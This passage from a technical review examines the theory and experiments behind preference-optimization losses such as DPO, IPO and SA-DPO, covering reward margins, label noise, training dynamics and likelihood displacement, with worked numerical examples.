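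The clusters must also be extremely tight. With 4,096-dimensional representations, as in Llama-3.1-8B, and 875 examples per cluster, a typical prompt can be at most about 0.07 from its cluster's center. The centers of opposing clusters are 2 apart, so almost any reasonable method would separate the data.

"Correct" in this theorem means only that the reward margin is positive, so the model may still be more likely to write the bad response than the good one. Im and Li point out that a margin capped at log 3 cannot make the good response more likely if the reference model favored the bad one by more than 3^(1/β) to 1, or about 59,000 to 1 when β is 0.1. At the same β, the guaranteed minimum margin of 0.03 makes the good response more likely only if the reference model favored the bad one by less than about 1.3 to 1.

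The proof requires narrow margins, which is its most important feature for the dispute over wide ones. It derives low ranking error from margins between 0.03 and 1.1, and the guarantee doesn't get stronger as margins widen within that range. The proof also doesn't cover what happens if training continues.

Im and Li's experiments tested the trend but not the bound. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 personas from an Anthropic dataset. With more personas, margins grew more slowly on both training and test statements, as the theory predicts. When they trained all the weights, the test error of three models rose almost linearly with the number of personas. Some of this extra error may come from comparing runs that had not progressed equally far, since margins grow more slowly with more personas.

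### Wrong labels

A second paper by Im and Li, *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025), allows some of the labels to be wrong. They cite evidence that more than a quarter of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of human preferences, are noisy. Their theorem covers DPO and two other losses, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic curve with a squared penalty and a hinge (a penalty that falls in a straight line to zero), respectively.

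The setup has a single value and two opposing clusters, this time on the surface of a sphere. A number that we can call the concentration, c, measures how tightly each cluster gathers around its center. Each of the N training labels is flipped at random with the same probability, the noise rate. If the centers are far enough apart and training is short enough, then with high probability the ranking error on new prompts is at most a constant times

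e^(−dc² / (5(2 + c)))

where d is the number of dimensions. The noise rate doesn't appear in this formula. It matters only through a condition, which is that the rate must be below

½ − (a constant) × ((2 + c) / c) × √(log N / N)

If the unknown constant and the concentration were both 1, the tolerable share of wrong labels would rise from about 1% with 200 training examples to 31% with 2,000 and 43% with 20,000.

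Intuitively, random label errors partly cancel. If 30% of labels are wrong, 70% of examples push the weights one way and 30% push them the other, so the average push still points in the right direction but is only 40% as large. The sampling error in that average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of examples, so matching the accuracy of clean labels takes about 1/0.4², or six, times as many examples. At a noise rate of 40%, it takes 25 times as many. At 50%, more data doesn't help, and the expected error is ½.

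Im and Li checked this on two behaviors from Anthropic's evaluation data. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average representations of statements for and against "willingness to make acausal trades" (deals between agents that cannot communicate) were 18.3 apart. For "desire to remove safety precautions" they were 5.1 apart. Accuracy on the first behavior held up at higher noise rates than accuracy on the second. The distance also depended on the model. For the safety behavior, it was 3.3 in a smaller Llama and 7.2 in the version of Llama-3.1-8B that Meta trained to follow instructions, which was also the most robust of the three models.

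The protection against bad labels comes from the separation already present in the model before preference training and from the amount of data, not from wide reward margins. In longer runs, contradictory labels also limit how large the margins grow, but the theorem covers too short a period of training for this to matter.

### A different target for each pair

A more careful method can require a wide margin only where people have a strong preference. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) do this in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* by asking a judge which of two preferences is stronger. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, the reward difference should be larger between A and B than between C and D. The loss therefore uses the model's current margin on the weaker pair as the target margin for the stronger pair.

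Scale was a problem here too, because the loss was unstable when nothing limited the margins. Chittepu and colleagues therefore restrict each target to between zero and a fixed maximum. They also stop the training signal from flowing through the target, because otherwise the model could lower its loss by reversing the weaker preference.

The theoretical support is a bound for linear rewards, Theorem K.1, which they treat as intuition only. The usual argument for linear rewards shows why targets that differ between pairs make sense. Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, that the weights have total length at most B, and that z is the difference between the features of a pair's two responses. Give each pair its own target m, chosen without looking at the trained model. For n independent training pairs,

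ranking error ≤ (share of training pairs that miss their targets) + O( (B / √n) × typical size of |z| / m )

plus a small term for bad luck in the sample. The proof divides each pair's feature difference by its target. Every pair then has a target of 1, and the standard margin bound applies. Doubling all the weights doubles B as well as the margins, so inflated outputs gain nothing.

Suppose B is 10 and two responses are so similar that |z| is only 0.05. Their margin can never exceed 0.5, so with a uniform target of 1 the pair counts against the model whatever it learns. A target of 0.1 is achievable, and it adds no more to the penalty than a target of 2 does for a pair with |z| equal to 1.

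Im and Li's last-layer setting fits this argument, because the representations stay fixed and the margin is linear in the weights. Ordinary DPO changes the representations as well. The method of Chittepu and colleagues also takes its targets from a slowly updated copy of the model being trained, but the argument needs targets that don't depend on the result of training.

### Can a good loss hide bad rankings?

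In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) make the boldest theoretical claim for margins. They argue that a target margin is necessary because, without one, a model can reach a nearly optimal loss and still rank pairs wrongly.

Their Theorem 4.3 concerns a class of scoring functions, such as all the reward functions a given network can represent. The class must include the function that scores every response zero. For any pair of responses, it must also include a function that ranks the first higher and another that ranks the second higher. The theorem relies most on its third assumption. However small a tolerance we choose, there must be some pair of responses whose scores no function in the class can separate by more than that tolerance. Mohri and Zhong give near-synonyms as an example.

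The proof puts all the probability on one such pair. Suppose no function in the class can separate the pair's scores by more than 0.01. The best achievable logistic loss is then 0.688, and the function that scores everything zero has a loss of 0.693, only 0.005 worse. But this function ranks the pair wrongly, because the paper counts a tie as a preference for the response listed first, and the proof lists the dispreferred response first. As the maximum separation shrinks, the difference in loss approaches zero while the ranking error stays at 100%. Being close to the best loss in its class therefore does not limit a model's ranking error.

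The tie-breaking rule doesn't matter. Since the class can rank any pair in either order, it also contains a function that scores the wrong response higher, by at most 0.01. That function's loss is within 0.01 of the best, and its error is 100% under any tie-breaking rule.

The theorem depends on inseparable pairs, which are harder to find in language models than the paper suggests. A pair is inseparable only if every model in the class gives its two responses similar scores. If some model separates a pair by 0.01 and the class allows larger outputs, multiplying them by 1,000 separates the pair by 10. Mohri and Zhong assume that outputs can grow without limit when they prove, in Theorem 5.5, that plain DPO ranks correctly on finite data that some model can order correctly. A class that allows this cannot satisfy the third assumption of Theorem 4.3. Strictly speaking, a model with a finite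 vocabulary and a maximum length cannot satisfy it either. Such a model has only finitely many pairs, so one of them would have to be completely inseparable, which the second assumption rules out.

The abstract also goes further than the theorem, stating that ranking error can stay high when the loss falls to zero. In the proof, the loss never gets far below 0.69. A misranked or tied pair has a logistic loss of at least log 2, or about 0.693, so an average loss of 0.1 means that at most about 14% of pairs are misranked. This bound doesn't require a target margin.

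The warning still applies to pairs that a model can barely separate, because the loss is almost the same whether the model ranks them correctly or not. In a real dataset, the number of errors that barely affect the loss in this way is limited by how common such pairs are, and if the pairs really are near-synonyms, many of the errors will be harmless.

### Targets beyond the model's reach

The positive result in the same paper is simple to derive. Let Φ be a loss that falls as the margin grows, and subtract a target γ from the margin before applying it. A misranked pair has a margin of zero or less, so its shifted loss is at least Φ(−γ). Averaging over all pairs gives

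ranking error ≤ (average shifted loss) / Φ(−γ)

With γ at zero, this is the calculation that gave 14% above. A larger γ increases both the denominator and the loss. Suppose a model has a margin of exactly 3 on every pair, so it makes no errors. With the logistic loss, the bound on its error is 7% for a target of 0, 10% for a target of 1 and 23% for a target of 3. For pairs ranked correctly, raising the target always loosens the logistic bound unless training also widens the margins.

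Sometimes it can't respond. If no margin can exceed a capacity K and γ is larger than K, even a perfect ranker has an average shifted loss of at least Φ(K − γ), so the bound cannot fall below

Φ(K − γ) / Φ(−γ)

The cubic hinge, a loss that Mohri and Zhong recommend for models with limited capacity, equals (1 − margin + γ)³ when that is positive and zero otherwise. The lowest possible bounds for a capacity of 5 are as follows.

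| Target margin γ | Logistic loss | Cubic hinge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% |
| 5 | 14% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 50% | 16% |
| 20 | 75% | 44% |

At a target of 10, the logistic floor is log(1 + e⁵) / log(1 + e¹⁰), or about 5/10, and the cubic floor is (6/11)³. These floors limit what the bound can guarantee, but a model with a margin of 5 on every pair still ranks all of them correctly.

Mohri and Zhong also derive a best target by assuming that training always ends a fixed distance above the lowest achievable loss. If that distance is 0.1 and the capacity is 5, the logistic bound is 15% at a target of 0, falls to 7% at about 2.3, and rises to 51% at 10. This is the paper's strongest argument for a moderate target. Because language models have very large capacities in principle, they advise making the target as large as stable training allows. That advice depends on the assumption that a larger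 target doesn't leave training further from its optimum.

A target margin doesn't fix the example in Theorem 4.3 either. The capacity on the example's only pair is 0.01, so with a target of 1 the floor is 99%. The theorem that is supposed to restore the guarantee therefore provides almost none for this pair, even though the pair was meant to show why the theorem is needed.

The cubic hinge heavily penalizes a model for ranking a mislabeled pair correctly, which the floors don't reflect. Suppose a model ranks such a pair correctly and so has a margin of −5 on it. With a target of 1, the logistic loss is 6 and the cubic loss is 343. Mohri and Zhong trained on HH-RLHF with a target of 1 and report a final ranking accuracy of 71.6% for the logistic loss, 94.5% for the squared loss of IPO and 99.7% for the cubic hinge. They don't specify whether they held out the test pairs. If a quarter of the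 labels are noisy, as the work cited by Im and Li suggests, matching 99.7% of the labels looks more like memorization than better judgment.

### Smaller targets for similar responses

Mohri and Zhong's practical proposal is structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO), which sets each target in proportion to the difference in meaning between the two responses:

loss = −log σ(reward margin − τ × distance between the responses)

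The distance comes from a separate model that represents texts as vectors, and τ sets the overall size of the targets. Near-synonyms get a target close to zero because, as in the linear case, a uniform target would require a difference that the model may be unable to produce, or could produce only by relying on accidental wording. An accompanying bound, Theorem 6.6, allows a different target for each pair, but it applies to a version of the loss that divides each pair's term by Φ(−target), which the SA-DPO formula leaves out.

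Mohri and Zhong tested plain DPO and SA-DPO on 100 pairs of responses with the same meaning but different wording. Plain DPO stalled at a loss of 0.17 and a margin of about 1.7, while SA-DPO reached a loss of 0.003 and a margin of about 6.3. SA-DPO's margin was almost four times as wide, which by their own argument is the kind of artificial distinction a good method should avoid. The result is hard to reconcile with their interpretation that SA-DPO relaxes the demand on synonyms, since plain DPO's target margin is already zero and SA-DPO's cannot be lower.

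The comparison with SimPO, which uses one target for all pairs, is fairer because Mohri and Zhong chose τ to give both methods the same average target, 0.7. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Argilla's public preference dataset DPO-Mix-7k and measured the margin satisfaction rate, the share of test pairs whose margin exceeded its target. They reported accuracy separately for pairs above and below the median distance in meaning between the two responses.

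| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin satisfaction rate | 58.0% | 63.0% | 72.3% |
| Ranking accuracy, distinct responses | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Ranking accuracy, similar responses | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

The share of pairs that met the target was 14 percentage points higher with SA-DPO than with DPO, but ranking accuracy was only about 2 points higher. Most of the additional pairs that met the target must already have been ranked correctly, or have been offset by others that became misranked. Accuracy gains were larger on the fifth of UltraFeedback pairs with the most similar responses, where Llama-3-8B ranked 59% correctly after DPO, 65% after SimPO and 70% after SA-DPO. This is the paper's best evidence that fitting the target to each pair helps.

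Mohri and Zhong also compared written answers to 200 conversational prompts. An automated judge preferred SA-DPO's answer to DPO's 58.5% of the time. With so few prompts, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points. The result favors SA-DPO, but the prompts were ordinary chat and didn't test safety.

### Prompts outside the training distribution

Like the boosting bounds, all four theoretical results cover only data from the training distribution. They limit only the average ranking error, so a model can satisfy them and still fail completely on rare prompts. For example, a model that misranks 1% of pairs overall could misrank every pair about a certain kind of dangerous request, if such requests make up less than 1% of the data. When the prompts change, that kind of request may become common, and the bound no longer applies. Im and Li state that their first paper covers only test data that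 match the training data, and they leave other cases to future work.

Their growth equation does predict how the model handles a value that was absent from training. In their analysis, the new value lies in a direction perpendicular to all the trained ones, so its prompts resemble the training prompts only through the component that every prompt shares. Through that component, training shifts the model's answers equally for statements that fit the new value and statements that conflict with it, although the right answers are opposite. The model therefore gets about half of them right, however long training continues and however wide the margins on the trained values. Real representations are not perfectly perpendicular, and ordinary training changes them, so some safety training may well carry over to unfamiliar requests. How much carries over depends on what the model represents as similar,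 which the margins on the training pairs don't measure.

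## Models of training: how far each loss pushes the margin

The guarantee that Im and Li proved for DPO covers training only until some margin reaches about 1.1. Training can continue past that point because, on consistently labeled pairs, the DPO loss falls with every further increase in the margin. Other losses stop widening a pair's margin at a fixed size, and simple mathematical models of training can show how much difference this makes.

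### Why DPO has no resting point

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) argues that DPO is prone to overfitting because its ideal margin is infinite when everyone prefers one response to another. DPO divides reward differences by beta to get changes in log-probability, and an infinite margin stays infinite whatever beta is. The ideal DPO model therefore assigns the dispreferred response zero probability, even when beta is set high to keep the model close to the reference model.

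The pull toward the reference model weakens gradually as agreement rises. With beta at 0.1, the ideal change in the likelihood gap is 14 when 80% of people agree, 46 when 99% do, and 69 when 99.9% do.

A small sample of judges can look unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer a response, three judges will all choose it 51% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that this affects RLHF less because its separate reward model usually underfits the data, which keeps the rewards finite. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

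In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) proved that the margin grows without limit for any beta, provided that no response appears in two pairs and the model can adjust each response separately. Beta can slow this growth but can't stop it. The assumptions are more realistic than they look, since most datasets have one verdict per pair and language models have far more parameters than training pairs.

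### IPO's fixed target

The remedy that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed, IPO, rewards a response for its probability of winning a comparison, which can't exceed 1. An improvement from 99% to 100% then counts no more than one from 50% to 51%. For a single pair, the loss becomes

loss = (change in likelihood gap − 1/(2τ))²

The change is the trained model's likelihood gap minus the reference model's, and τ plays the same role as beta. In the earlier worked example, the gap rose from −2 to 6, a change of 8. With τ at 0.1, the target for the change is 5, so IPO would shrink the gap, while DPO would keep widening it.

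IPO's target margin is finite, but a small τ can still make it extreme. If the reference model gives two responses equal probability and everyone prefers the first, IPO raises the first response's probability to 62% with τ at 1 and to 99.3% with τ at 0.1. DPO raises it to 100% in both cases. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed this difference in toy problems with three or four possible responses and left tests on language models to future work.

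*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) showed that many preference losses, including those of DPO and IPO, are standard classification losses applied to the reward margin. The table gives each loss's push toward a wider margin, which is the negative of its slope. The hinge and squared losses here have a target margin of 1.

| Reward margin | DPO (logistic) | SLiC (hinge) | IPO (squared) |
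|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0 | −2 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0 | −8 |

DPO always pushes the margin up, but less strongly as the margin grows. SLiC stops pushing once the margin reaches its target, and IPO pulls the margin back if it overshoots. Tang and colleagues compared such losses in a controlled setting and on a summarization task. With a suitable beta for each, all the losses reached similar trade-offs between performance and distance from the reference model. A developer may therefore be able to get most of the benefit of a target margin by tuning beta and stopping DPO in time.

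A fixed target has its own flaw. Further evidence that one response is better than another can shrink the margin between them, as Fisch and colleagues showed with a chain of preferences. Suppose judges prefer A to B and B to C, and the target is 5. IPO puts A 10 above C. If a judge then confirms that A is better than C, IPO pushes that gap toward 5 as well, and the compromise puts A only 6.7 above C.

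Fisch and colleagues therefore set each pair's target margin from the scores of an explicit reward model. They tested this on summaries, varying how often the longer summary won in the training data. Their method beat both DPO and IPO when the longer summary won half the time or less, which conflicted with the judge, a scoring model that preferred longer summaries. IPO also has a finite target, but that alone did not make it robust to biased data.

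### When endless growth is harmless

In linear classifiers, endless margin growth can even help. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) studies logistic regression, which uses the same loss as DPO, on data that a flat boundary can separate perfectly. The weights grow without limit, but their direction converges to that of the boundary with the widest margin relative to the size of the weights. This convergence is very slow, which helps explain why further training can be worthwhile after the classifier stops making training errors, and even while its validation loss is rising.

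*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extends the result to large training steps and finds that the direction approaches its limit at a rate of 1/log t, where t is the number of steps. At that rate, halving the error left after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps.

The result carries over to DPO when training changes only the last layer, as in Im and Li's proofs, but not to ordinary DPO. The result still means a growing margin is not by itself a sign of overfitting.

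### One equation for the likelihood gap

Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, reduce training to a single equation. They imagine a model that can write only two responses, the preferred and the dispreferred one, and that learns in infinitely small steps. Let g be the likelihood gap, and suppose that the reference model finds both responses equally likely, so that g starts at zero and the reward margin is βg. (Any other reference model would only shift the starting point.) The gap then grows at a rate equal to the slope of the loss:

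DPO: dg/dt = β σ(−βg)

IPO: dg/dt = τ − 2τ²g

Time t is in units that absorb the learning rate. To solve the DPO equation, write u for e^(βg), which turns it into u + log u = β²t + 1. Once u is large, log u hardly matters, so

g ≈ (1/β) log(β²t)

DPO's gap therefore never stops growing, but each tenfold increase in training time adds only the same fixed amount, which is 23 when beta is 0.1. IPO's gap approaches 1/(2τ) exponentially. With beta and τ both at 0.1, the equations give these gaps:

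| Time | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 22 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 46 | 5.0 |
| 100,000 | 69 | 5.0 |

IPO's gap grows faster at first, but DPO's overtakes it shortly before time 100.

DPO keeps widening the gap even with a target margin. With a target of γ, the push becomes β σ(γ − βg), which is larger than without a target and still positive at every gap. Xu and colleagues point out that this only shifts the starting point of the same curve. By the formula for large t, the target eventually makes the gap larger by γ/β, the same increase as from training e^γ times as long. A target of 1 therefore has the same effect as training 2.7 times as long, and a target of 3 the same effect as training 20 times as long.

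### Wrong labels as a brake

Inconsistent labels do stop DPO. Suppose that a fraction ε of the labels is wrong. Correct labels widen the gap and wrong ones narrow it, and averaging the two gives

dg/dt = (1 − ε) β σ(−βg) − ε β σ(βg) = β [σ(−βg) − ε]

Growth ends when σ(−βg) has fallen to ε, which happens at

g = (1/β) log((1 − ε)/ε)

With beta at 0.1 and 5% of labels wrong, the gap settles at about 29, which is a reward margin of 2.9. At that margin the model predicts that the preferred response wins 95% of comparisons, which matches the labels. If only 1% of labels are wrong, the gap still stops growing, at about 46. Under IPO, wrong labels only move the resting point from 1/(2τ) to (1 − 2ε)/(2τ), where ε is the share of wrong labels, and the gap approaches it at the same speed as it would without them.

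The averaging step treats every pair as if it had both right and wrong labels, but in a typical dataset each pair has one label. A model flexible enough to memorize each pair could widen every margin forever in the direction its label favors, as in the proof by Fisch and colleagues. Random label errors limit this growth only to the extent that pairs influence one another.

Label smoothing avoids this problem by writing the doubt into the loss for every pair:

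loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(reward margin) − ε log σ(−reward margin)

Label smoothing gives each pair a finite margin at which its loss is lowest, even if the pair's label is correct. Xu and colleagues added label smoothing with ε = 0.05 to SimPO, which has no reference model, and called the result TPO-S.

### Gaps in real training runs

To test the equations, Xu and colleagues trained models on correct and incorrect solutions to math problems, with β and τ both set to 0.1. Their largest set of comparisons covers seven models.

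| Model | Final gap, DPO | Final gap, IPO (target 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,540 | about 5 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 629 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 579 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 504 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 367 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 305 | 5.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 204 | 0.5 |

Qwen3-8B was the main test model, and DPO's gaps on the other six ranged from 204 to 629. IPO's gaps were all small, though some were well short of the target. When Xu and colleagues varied τ to lower the target from 50 to 2.5, IPO's gap fell from 46 to 3.3, then rose to 4.9 at the smallest target.

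The equation describes the shape of the gap's growth under DPO fairly well, accounting for 85% of the variance in the main run, but it badly underestimates the size. A gap of 1,540 means a reward margin of about 154, at which the pair's own push is roughly 10^(−67), so the logarithmic formula would need an impossibly long run to reach that gap. Xu and colleagues handle the difference by fitting an "effective beta", which is 4.4 times smaller than the real one in this experiment, but even that would leave a push below 10^(−15). Something outside the two-response model must be driving the growth. Candidates include updates for other pairs, which share the same weights, and the Adam optimizer, which rescales gradients so that even small ones can produce sizable steps.

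The final gap under DPO also varies widely with the random seed. Four runs that differed only in their seed had gaps of 152, 348, 785 and 2,219 after 1,000 steps. With the same four seeds, the IPO gaps were between 4.9 and 7.1.

The formula did better on the test with flipped labels. As the share of flipped labels rose from zero to 5%, 10% and 20%, DPO's gap fell from 1,041 to 114, 97 and 64. With the fitted beta, the formula gives 130, 97 and 61 for the three noisy runs. The initial drop is ninefold, which is less than the spread between seeds, so this series alone would be weak evidence. But flipping 10% of labels also cut the gap on three larger or different datasets, from 465 to 44, from 257 to 41 and from 160 to 46. The fitted beta is less dependable, because its ratio to the real beta varied more than twofold between datasets and nobody can yet predict that ratio.

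### Does a smaller gap change accuracy?

Xu and colleagues then varied label smoothing in TPO-S while training an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs.

| Label smoothing ε | Resting point by formula | Final gap | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46 | 1,605 | 52% |
| 0.03 | 35 | 1,264 | 52% |
| 0.05 | 29 | 832 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 22 | 455 | 49% |
| 0.2 | 14 | 341 | 51% |

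The gaps fell in the predicted order but were 21 to 36 times the formula's values (Xu and colleagues round this to 25 to 35). Differing units may explain part of the mismatch. TPO-S computes its loss from log-probabilities averaged over tokens, so its resting point of 29 is a difference per token, while a gap of 832 only makes sense as a total over a whole response. For a 300-token response, that total is less than 3 per token. If the units do differ, these runs stopped far short of their resting points, and the gaps fell in the predicted order because smoothing weakens the push from the first step.

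The sweep also can't show that the gaps had stopped growing, because they would be finite after 5,000 steps either way. For SimPO without smoothing, Xu and colleagues report only that the gap passed 500 and was still growing, and three of the smoothed runs also ended above 500.

In this test, accuracy stayed the same despite a nearly fivefold change in the gap. This is weak evidence against both the idea that wider gaps reliably improve a model and the idea that they reliably damage it. Each setting had only one run, and accuracy was near 50%, which is what guessing would give on pairs, so there was little learning for the gap to help or harm. The accuracy figures also come from each run's best checkpoint, while the gap figures come from the end of the run. The test did not measure safety.

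A comparison on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, is more informative because it averages five runs per method.

| IFEval accuracy (%) | DeepSeek 8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO with label smoothing (TPO-S) | 66.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 |
| SimPO | 66.5 | 60.9 | 73.9 |
| DPO | 65.1 | 60.6 | 71.9 |
| DPO with label smoothing | 64.1 | 59.8 | 70.6 |
| IPO | 64.2 | 59.7 | 70.3 |

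IPO scored below DPO on all three models, which suggests that having a finite resting point is not what matters most. Label smoothing helped SimPO by an average of 1.1 points and hurt DPO by 1.0. The gain for SimPO was clear only on Ministral, and on the DeepSeek model it was within the noise. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to DPO's reference model, which they say already restrains the margin, so restraining it further removes useful training signal. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their own finding that DPO's gap grows without limit.

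One of their experiments suggests that DPO's fading push can itself be a problem. Replacing the reference model with the current model resets every margin to zero, which restores the full push. On math problems, DPO with a frozen reference ranked at most 50% of pairs correctly. Replacing the reference every 2,000 steps raised this to 68%, and every 200 steps to 73%.

Accuracy also tended to rise with the gap when Xu and colleagues varied how strongly DPO pushes down the dispreferred response. Across eight settings on 50 hard training examples, accuracy rose from 66% at a gap of 58 to 88% at 249, 98% at 493 and 100% at 864, then fell to 98% at 1,067. This relationship is partly true by definition, because an example counts as correct when its own gap is positive, and it is weak evidence about new prompts. On competition problems from AIME, where success means writing a correct answer, the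 correlation between gap and accuracy was only 0.13. Accuracy there peaked at gaps of about 10 to 30 and then declined, but with 30 problems and a success rate near 12%, the peak depends on a few answers.

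## Measured probabilities: how the margin can widen while good responses become less likely

The likelihood gap and the reward margin both compare one response with another. Neither fixes the probability of either response, and safety depends on what the model is likely to write. Take the pair from the first worked example, which starts at −40 for the preferred response and −38 for the dispreferred one, with beta at 0.1. Suppose that training now ends at −45 and −60:

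- implicit reward of the preferred response: 0.1 × (−45 + 40) = −0.5
- implicit reward of the dispreferred response: 0.1 × (−60 + 38) = −2.2
- reward margin: −0.5 + 2.2 = 1.7
- predicted probability that a judge prefers the preferred response: σ(1.7) = 0.85

This run has better training metrics than the earlier one, which ended with log-probabilities of −39 and −45 and a margin of 0.8. Its margin is wider, and its loss on the pair is 0.17 instead of 0.37. But the preferred response is now about 150 times less likely than before training, while in the earlier run it became almost three times more likely. The margin is wide only because the probability of the dispreferred response fell much further.

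This is called likelihood displacement. The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so any probability the two responses lose must go to responses outside the pair, and the margin doesn't depend on which responses gain it. The implicit reward of the preferred response can at least be used to detect the loss, because it is negative exactly when that response is less likely under the trained model than under the reference model.

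### A positive margin with the wrong response still ahead

A model can have a positive margin and still favor the rejected response, as the worked pair showed when training stopped early. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen even with the ideal model. That model's log-likelihood gap between the preferred and rejected responses is the reference model's gap plus the true reward difference divided by beta. If the reference gap is −30, the reward difference is 2 and beta is 0.1, the ideal gap is −30 + 2/0.1 = −10. The margin is then 2 and the predicted preference is 88%, yet the model is about 22,000 times as likely to write the rejected response as the preferred one.

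Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO matches RLHF only when the reference model is good enough to rule this out. That conclusion is too strong, because RLHF has the same optimum of −10, and the algebra behind DPO works for negative gaps as well as positive ones. When every label favors the same response, DPO has no finite optimum and should eventually push the gap above zero, but this may take very long. If the gap starts at −30, the margin is already 3 by the time the gap reaches zero, and the weight on each update has dropped from 0.5 to 0.05. If the gap starts at −2, the weight at that point is still 0.45.

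They also show that, as beta becomes very large, the DPO loss approaches a hinge that penalizes a model only when its likelihood gap between the good and bad responses is smaller than the reference model's. For the worked pair, this target is −2, so a model could meet it while still favoring the bad response. At ordinary betas, the loss still rewards widening the gap beyond the target, but the per-token comparison by Meng and colleagues suggests that the model continues to favor the bad response in many pairs.

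The proposed remedy is a target margin of γ × (1/π_ref(y_w) + 1/π_ref(y_l)). Taken literally, this is hard to use with whole responses because the sum in brackets varies so much. It is about 2.7 × 10^17 for the worked pair and would be nearly 500 million times larger for a pair whose log-probabilities were both 20 lower, so no single γ suits both. A second version bases the target only on the reference model's gap. To require a final gap of at least 1, the worked pair would need a modest target margin of about 0.1 × (1 + 2) = 0.3. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 32.6% on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard when trained with the first version and 28.9% with DPO, with an uncertainty of about two points on each figure.

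### Why both probabilities can fall together

An update that should raise the preferred response can lower it, because both responses depend on the same weights. Let g_w be the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability, which is the direction in the space of weights that raises it fastest, and let g_l be the same for the dispreferred response. A DPO step on the pair moves the weights along g_w − g_l. For a small step, the changes are proportional to

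preferred response: (length of g_w)² − g_w · g_l

dispreferred response: g_w · g_l − (length of g_l)²

The first minus the second is the squared length of g_w − g_l, which can't be negative, so a small step never shrinks the gap on its own pair. The probability of each response can still rise or fall.

| Squared length of g_w | Squared length of g_l | g_w · g_l | Preferred | Dispreferred | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
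| 4 | 9 | 3 | +1 | −6 | +7 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

Both responses become less likely when the inner product g_w · g_l exceeds the squared length of g_w, and both become more likely when it exceeds the squared length of g_l. Researchers call this coupling gradient entanglement. It affects every loss that depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities, including IPO while the margin is below its target. Changing the target affects how long the updates continue, but not their direction.

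The inner product tends to be large when the responses are similar. Two polite refusals probably share most of what makes each of them likely, so lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other.

### Training "No" over "Never"

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, tested DPO on single prompts with one-token answers. Each prompt asked a model whether it would say a certain statement. After a round of ordinary fine-tuning on such answers, each run applied 100 steps of DPO to one prompt, and each setting had up to ten usable runs. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two steps, and how that token stood at the end.

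| Model | Preference | Largest fall | After 100 steps, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96% to 27% | 18 points higher |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% to 1% | A main gainer in only 1 of 8 runs |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 99% to 77% | 71 points higher |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% to 44% | 84 points higher |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% to 3% | Not among the main gainers |
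| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% to 39% | 86 points higher |

The second case is the alarming one. Five steps into training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 40 percentage points on average, and it was a main gainer in all eight runs. By step 25, "no" with a space in front, another spelling of the right answer, had replaced it, gaining 90 points. In Gemma-2B, forms of "yes" were main gainers in only a few runs. In four of the six settings, the preferred token ended up more likely than it began (last column), so the largest falls overstate the lasting damage. With IPO, "Yes" still gained 50 points in OLMo-1B by step 25 before forms of "no" replaced it.

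This happens because of how a model scores tokens. It turns the prompt into a vector, called the hidden representation, and scores each token by the inner product of that vector with the token's output vector. Training on a pair moves the hidden representation along the difference between the two tokens' output vectors, which raises the score of every token whose output vector points in that direction.

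A made-up example with two dimensions, negativity and plainness, shows how the margin can widen while the good response becomes less likely. Let "No" be (2, 1), "Never" (3, 0) and "Yes" (−2, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 1), because "Never" is the more negative word. Moving the hidden representation by that amount changes the score of "No" by −1, of "Never" by −3 and of "Yes" by +3. If the probabilities start at 80%, 10% and 10%, they become 13%, 0.2% and 87%. "No" goes from 8 times as likely as "Never" to 59 times as likely, but the model's most likely answer is now "Yes".

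In all six settings, Razin and colleagues found that most of the difference vector was perpendicular to the preferred token's output vector. In Gemma-2B, with "No" preferred over "Never", the part along the output vector of "No" had length 0.16 and the perpendicular part had length 3.14.

They also proved that, with one training pair and one-token responses, the preferred token never loses probability if the hidden representation is frozen. Im and Li's proofs about DPO assume this kind of last-layer training, so they leave out the changes to the hidden representation that cause the drop in probability.

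### A score for risky pairs

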